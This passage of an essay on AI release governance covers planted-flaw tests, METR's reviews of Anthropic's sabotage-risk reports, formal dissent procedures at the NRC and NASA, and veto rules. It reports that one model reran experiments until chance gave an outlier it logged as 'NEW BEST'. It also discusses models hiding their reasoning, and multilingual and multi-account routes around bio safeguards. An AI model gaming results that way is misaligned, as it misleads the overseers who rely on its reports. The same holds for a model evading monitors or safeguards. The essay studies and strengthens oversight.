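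Planted tests could include flaws that appear on none of the lab's lists. The lab would compare how often testers found these flaws with how often they found familiar ones. If they found the unlisted flaws much less often, that would suggest they were working through a checklist. The test still couldn't measure how well they find flaws that nobody has thought of, because someone has to think of a flaw to plant it.

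Blinding, separate teams and planted tests can all fail if there is too little time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to probe Opus 4.6 for biological risks. The commentator Peter Wildeford, also quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that outside testers don't get enough time for meaningful tests. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for a group of staff to run about a dozen quick checks before it let Mythos Preview work as an agent on its internal systems. Planting a flaw would be a good way to find out how much reviewers can notice in a day.

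Time pressure also leads labs to use the models for testing. Anthropic discloses that staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6 itself and to analyse the results, and warns that teams may accept changes they don't fully understand. A model can bias a result without bad intentions. While trying to speed up a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a faster time by chance, and recorded an outlier as "NEW BEST". An AI analyst therefore needs the same rules as a human one, including a fixed number of runs that it can't extend.

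Much of the work can be done well before a launch. Testers can write the scoring rules and rehearse the analysis before the model exists. A lab can also run planted tests on copies of models it has already released, when nobody is waiting for an answer. Only the separate assessment has to wait for the finished model, so a lab most needs to reserve time for that step.

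## Could a lab publish dissent or give reviewers a veto?

Better tests can strengthen the evidence for a safety claim, but reviewers may still disagree about the claim by the launch date. James Hill was able to publish his own paper on LSND's data. The closest equivalent at an AI lab is a pair of reviews that Anthropic published in October 2025, alongside a report on the risks of its own models.

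### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible for Anthropic's deployed models. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally. Both the internal reviewers and METR accepted the risk estimate but doubted some of the evidence and arguments behind it.

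METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives each major claim separate ratings for the information provided, the reasoning, and whether METR agrees. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only "mostly" agreed that Claude Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its main objection was that the model might pursue a bad aim almost by instinct, without spelling it out in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely, and the objection only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. Separate ratings preserve information that a single vote would hide, as with the three reviewers who disagreed about the shield and the background.

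METR's review had much of its effect before it was published. An earlier draft listed 23 issues, 17 minor and 6 significant, while the published version lists 12, 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the 12 were new, so at least 11 of the original issues were no longer listed. This is stronger evidence than LSND provides that the prospect of a published objection improves a report, although METR also raised some points informally.

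One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct parts of its report. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus. A large physics collaboration would normally have kept arguing in private.

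Being open was easier because little depended on the outcome. Anthropic (2025) explains that Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold that would have required such a report, and the model was already in public use. The pilot therefore can't show whether Anthropic would publish a review that called an upcoming model too dangerous to release. METR also had to accept much of what it was told without verifying it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its questions, but had done only one interview when it published.

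### Disagreement in later risk reports

The next reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it called several supporting claims weak and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In May, METR (2026) published the review that found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. METR was also "uncertain" whether the risk must be low just because a model can't fully automate research. An AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

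Both reviews relied partly on weeks or months of public use without serious trouble, evidence that does not exist before a release. If METR had reviewed the case on automated research before the launch, METR and the lab might have ended up disagreeing openly.

METR published two versions of each of these reviews. One assesses the report METR originally received, and the other allows for the corrections it expected. METR recommends reading the first version. In the May review, the second version drops one significant and one minor issue but describes both in an appendix, so readers of either version can see what METR expected Anthropic to fix.

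Anthropic could have vetoed the May review. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But an evaluator may write more cautiously when the company can block publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, avoided this problem because the companies had no right to approve it. Even so, METR warns that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

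The most consequential disagreement so far came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report described AI as having sped up the company's research considerably without yet doubling its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just short of a doubling, and Anthropic said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the decision was.

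A lab's own judgment on such a close call can affect whether it must accept outside review. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to cross the threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused much of it. Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Trust had not done so.

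Anthropic went beyond this minimum in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR will publish its results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR responded by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

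That list is useful, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgement. The same applies to dissent, because readers who see an objection without its evidence learn that somebody is worried but have little help in deciding whether that person is right.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. A model may be good at finding gaps in an argument, but the assessment is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted, so a favourable review from one of them should count for very little.

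### Three ways to record a dissent

All these reviews come from a separate organisation or a specialist team. No lab is known to let individual members of its release committee publish their disagreement with the decision. The three proposals below adapt the physicists' procedures.

A lab could add a dissent section to the system card, where any reviewer who rejected a safety claim could write a page explaining why. Management could reply, but could remove only information that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. An outside referee would check the cuts. Anthropic already asks its internal and external reviewers to comment on its redactions. The main difficulty is legal, because if the model later caused harm, a published warning from the company's own reviewer would be powerful evidence against it in court. Lawyers would therefore push for vague wording, and executives might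 prefer reviewers who were unlikely to dissent.

A confidential dissent to the board or a regulator could include the dangerous details that a public statement must leave out, but the public would learn nothing and the recipients might not act. To be useful, the dissent should arrive before the launch, and the recipients should have to answer it in writing. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, internal comments went to the board and the trust before release. Anthropic now promises to send them "promptly" after the chief executive and responsible scaling officer have approved a risk report.

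The simplest option is to record refusals to endorse a claim. For example, the lab might state in the system card that five of seven reviewers endorsed the claim and two did not. This would be clearer than the names missing from CDF's paper, because readers would know the size of the committee and which claim the two had refused to endorse. Readers still wouldn't know why the two refused, but each dissenter could at least choose one of three reasons: the evidence is too weak, the risk is too high, or the company should not be doing this at all.

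A lab could combine all three by always publishing the count, publishing the reasons when that is safe, and sending the full version to the board. Making publication of the count compulsory matters most, because the count reveals no secrets and a company has few good reasons to withhold it.

### Signed or anonymous?

Haixin Dang wants dissenters to sign their reports so that readers can see whether a special interest is behind the dissent. At an AI lab, signing identifies dissenters to the people who set their pay. But readers of an anonymous dissent can't tell whether its author saw the evidence, or whether they work for a competitor.

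Anonymity may also fail to protect reviewers in a small group. If only one of seven reviewers is a virologist, everybody will know who wrote the objection about viruses. An objection would be harder to trace in a larger group, such as the at least 200 employees who receive each unredacted risk report under Anthropic's current policy.

As a compromise, dissenters could sign the copy that goes to the chair of the board's safety committee or to a trustee outside the company. That person would confirm that each dissenter had access to the evidence and had declared any conflicts of interest, and the lab would then publish the text without names. This would keep most of the protection Dang wants, provided employees trusted the person who knew their names.

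Anthropic's current policy lets staff choose who receives their reports and promises to protect them from retaliation, but it covers only reports of breaches. Reviewers who object to a conclusion need a similar channel.

### Two agencies with formal dissent procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a procedure for "differing professional opinions". An employee submits a written objection, and a small panel examines it. One panel member normally comes from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Under a separate procedure, staff who refuse to approve a document can attach their reasons, and managers have to respond.

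Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his objection, rejected his appeal in September 2014, and published the file. Outsiders could then read both sides, but the reactors had kept running throughout the process, which took more than a year, long enough for an AI lab to release several models.

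In 2016 seven NRC engineers who were worried about a flaw in the electrical supply to nuclear plants instead filed a petition of the kind that any member of the public can submit. So employees may prefer a public channel even when they have an internal one. NRC staff have also reported reprisals for expressing differing views, and the agency produced a study of the problem in 2018. These reports don't establish how often dissenters face reprisals. A lab could measure this by comparing dissenters' pay rises and promotions over the two years after they dissent with those of similar colleagues. It could also publish how many dissents it received and how many changed a decision.

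NASA strengthened its dissent procedures after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. Investigators found that organisational barriers had "stifled professional differences of opinion". Under NASA's rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and dissent formally. After a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts and their positions, and a more senior manager decides. The case can go as high as NASA's administrator. The middle option is useful because it separates people who would have chosen differently from people who think the decision needs another look.

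In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, declared themselves "no-go" for the next launch of the shuttle Discovery. They feared that foam would break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained his reasons in public. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the astronauts could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

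The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right. If the chance of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 50, it would still have come back 98% of the time. But everyone knew who had objected and who had accepted the risk. Scolese's career did not visibly suffer, and he served as NASA's acting administrator in 2009. It's harder to say whether a junior engineer could have objected as safely.

### How many reviewers should it take to stop a release?

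Griffin could overrule both men because neither had a veto. A lab could instead let one reviewer stop a release, or require a majority.

Suppose seven reviewers judge a model independently. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model and a 40% chance of objecting to an unsafe one. The last column is for a panel in which management has replaced three of the seven with people who never object. All these figures are invented.

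| Objections needed to stop the release | Safe model stopped | Unsafe model stopped | Unsafe model stopped if three reviewers never object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 97% | 87% |
| Two | 4% | 84% | 52% |
| Four (a majority) | 0.02% | 29% | 3% |

If any one reviewer can stop a release, the lab blocks nearly a third of its safe models. Requiring a majority to object almost never blocks a safe model, but it lets most unsafe models through and becomes nearly useless if management chooses three agreeable reviewers. Requiring two objections blocks fewer safe models than a single veto and stops more unsafe ones than a majority rule, though three agreeable reviewers would weaken it considerably too.

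Real reviewers are less independent than this. If all seven read the same summary of a faulty test, they may all miss the fault, and the 97% would be far too high.

The rule also affects how people behave. A reviewer who can cancel a launch alone will face intense pressure from management and may hesitate to object, so the 40% could fall. The reviewer could also use the veto to win an unrelated argument. Under a majority rule, executives facing four objectors need to persuade only one.

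A temporary delay would be easier for a dissenter to justify than a veto. Two objections could postpone a release for ten working days while the lab ran a check the objectors had named. The delay would expire unless the board's safety committee extended it. In the earlier example, waiting three months cost Maria and Paul's company $200 million, so at the same rate two weeks would cost about $31 million. If 4% of safe models faced such a delay, the average cost would be a little over $1 million per safe release.

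Executives could do nothing and wait for the delay to expire. To prevent this, the rule could keep the release on hold until the check is finished or the executives explain in the system card why they are going ahead without it. Each objection should also allow only one delay, since otherwise two people could postpone a release indefinitely.

None of these rules works if the executives who want the launch can choose the reviewers. The board could appoint reviewers for fixed terms and require its approval to remove them. When a dispute needs a fresh panel, the dissenters could propose one member, as they can at the NRC. For outside reviewers, Anthropic already excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and says that reviewers should not depend entirely on work from AI labs, and the trust must approve the choice. Planted flaws would also make it easy to spot a reviewer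 who approved all of them.

### Who is responsible for the decision?

A veto can make it less clear who is to blame. If the reviewers block a useful model or approve a dangerous one, the chief executive can say the reviewers decided. The reviewers also have power over a business they don't run. Physicists avoid this by giving one person the last word, as ATLAS does with its spokesperson.

A temporary delay largely addresses this concern because executives still make the final decision. They must first read and answer the objections, and the board can step in if it finds their answer unconvincing.

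Anthropic's policy goes further in one situation, when a decision to proceed depends largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the risk report, so either can block it. A veto makes sense here because any company could use that argument to excuse almost any risk. However, both bodies still rely on the company for most of their information.

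In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposes one way to improve that information. Internal auditors would check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board instead of to the executives. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. They would be well placed to check whether a lab had really answered its dissenters, but they would not decide whether a model was safe.

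In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Schuett and two colleagues discuss whether a separate board's decisions should be binding. Binding decisions are harder for executives to ignore, but they also give executives more reason to choose agreeable members. A lab therefore needs to consider how members are chosen when it decides whether the board's decisions are binding.

### An invented release decision

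The following example is fictional. It shows how a lab might combine a recorded count, a temporary delay and a published dissent.

A lab wants to release a model that could help people make biological weapons if its safeguards failed. The lab claims that fewer than 1% of attempts to get such help will succeed. Testers made 600 attempts and one succeeded, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate under those conditions is below about 0.8%. Five of the seven reviewers endorse the claim, but the other two, Lena and Omar, don't.

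Lena objects to the evidence, because all 600 attempts were in English and the safeguards may be weaker in other languages. Omar accepts the evidence but thinks 1% is too high. At that rate, somebody who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The head of testing replies in writing within three days. She concedes Lena's point and tells Omar that the lab suspends an account after five blocked requests, which would keep the chance below 5% per account. Omar answers that an attacker can open more accounts.

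Two objections are enough for a ten-day delay. Lena specifies the check, which is 100 attempts to get past the safeguards in each of eight other languages. Before it starts, she and the head of testing agree that if more than two attempts succeed in any language, the model will refuse all detailed biology questions in that language until the lab has improved the safeguards.

Ten of the 800 attempts succeed, nine of them in just two languages. The lab blocks detailed biology questions in those two languages and confirms that the block works. Lena withdraws her objection, but Omar maintains his and asks for stricter identity checks on new accounts, which would take two months. The board's safety committee reads his statement and the reply, and decides not to extend the delay. The chief executive approves the release and signs the decision.

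The system card includes this note:

> Six of seven reviewers endorse the claim that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the safeguards will succeed in the languages where the model answers detailed biology questions. The seventh does not, because a determined attacker could use many accounts. We accept that this risk remains. We chose not to delay the release by two months for identity checks, but will introduce them by 1 June. Two reviewers asked for a ten-day delay, during which we found weak safeguards in two languages. The model now refuses detailed biology questions in those languages. We made only 100 attempts in each language other than English, too few to show that the success rate is below 1% in each one. We will reconsider the release if we find anyone using several accounts to get around the safeguards.

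Omar's one-page statement follows without his name. The committee's chair knows who wrote it and has confirmed that he saw all the evidence.
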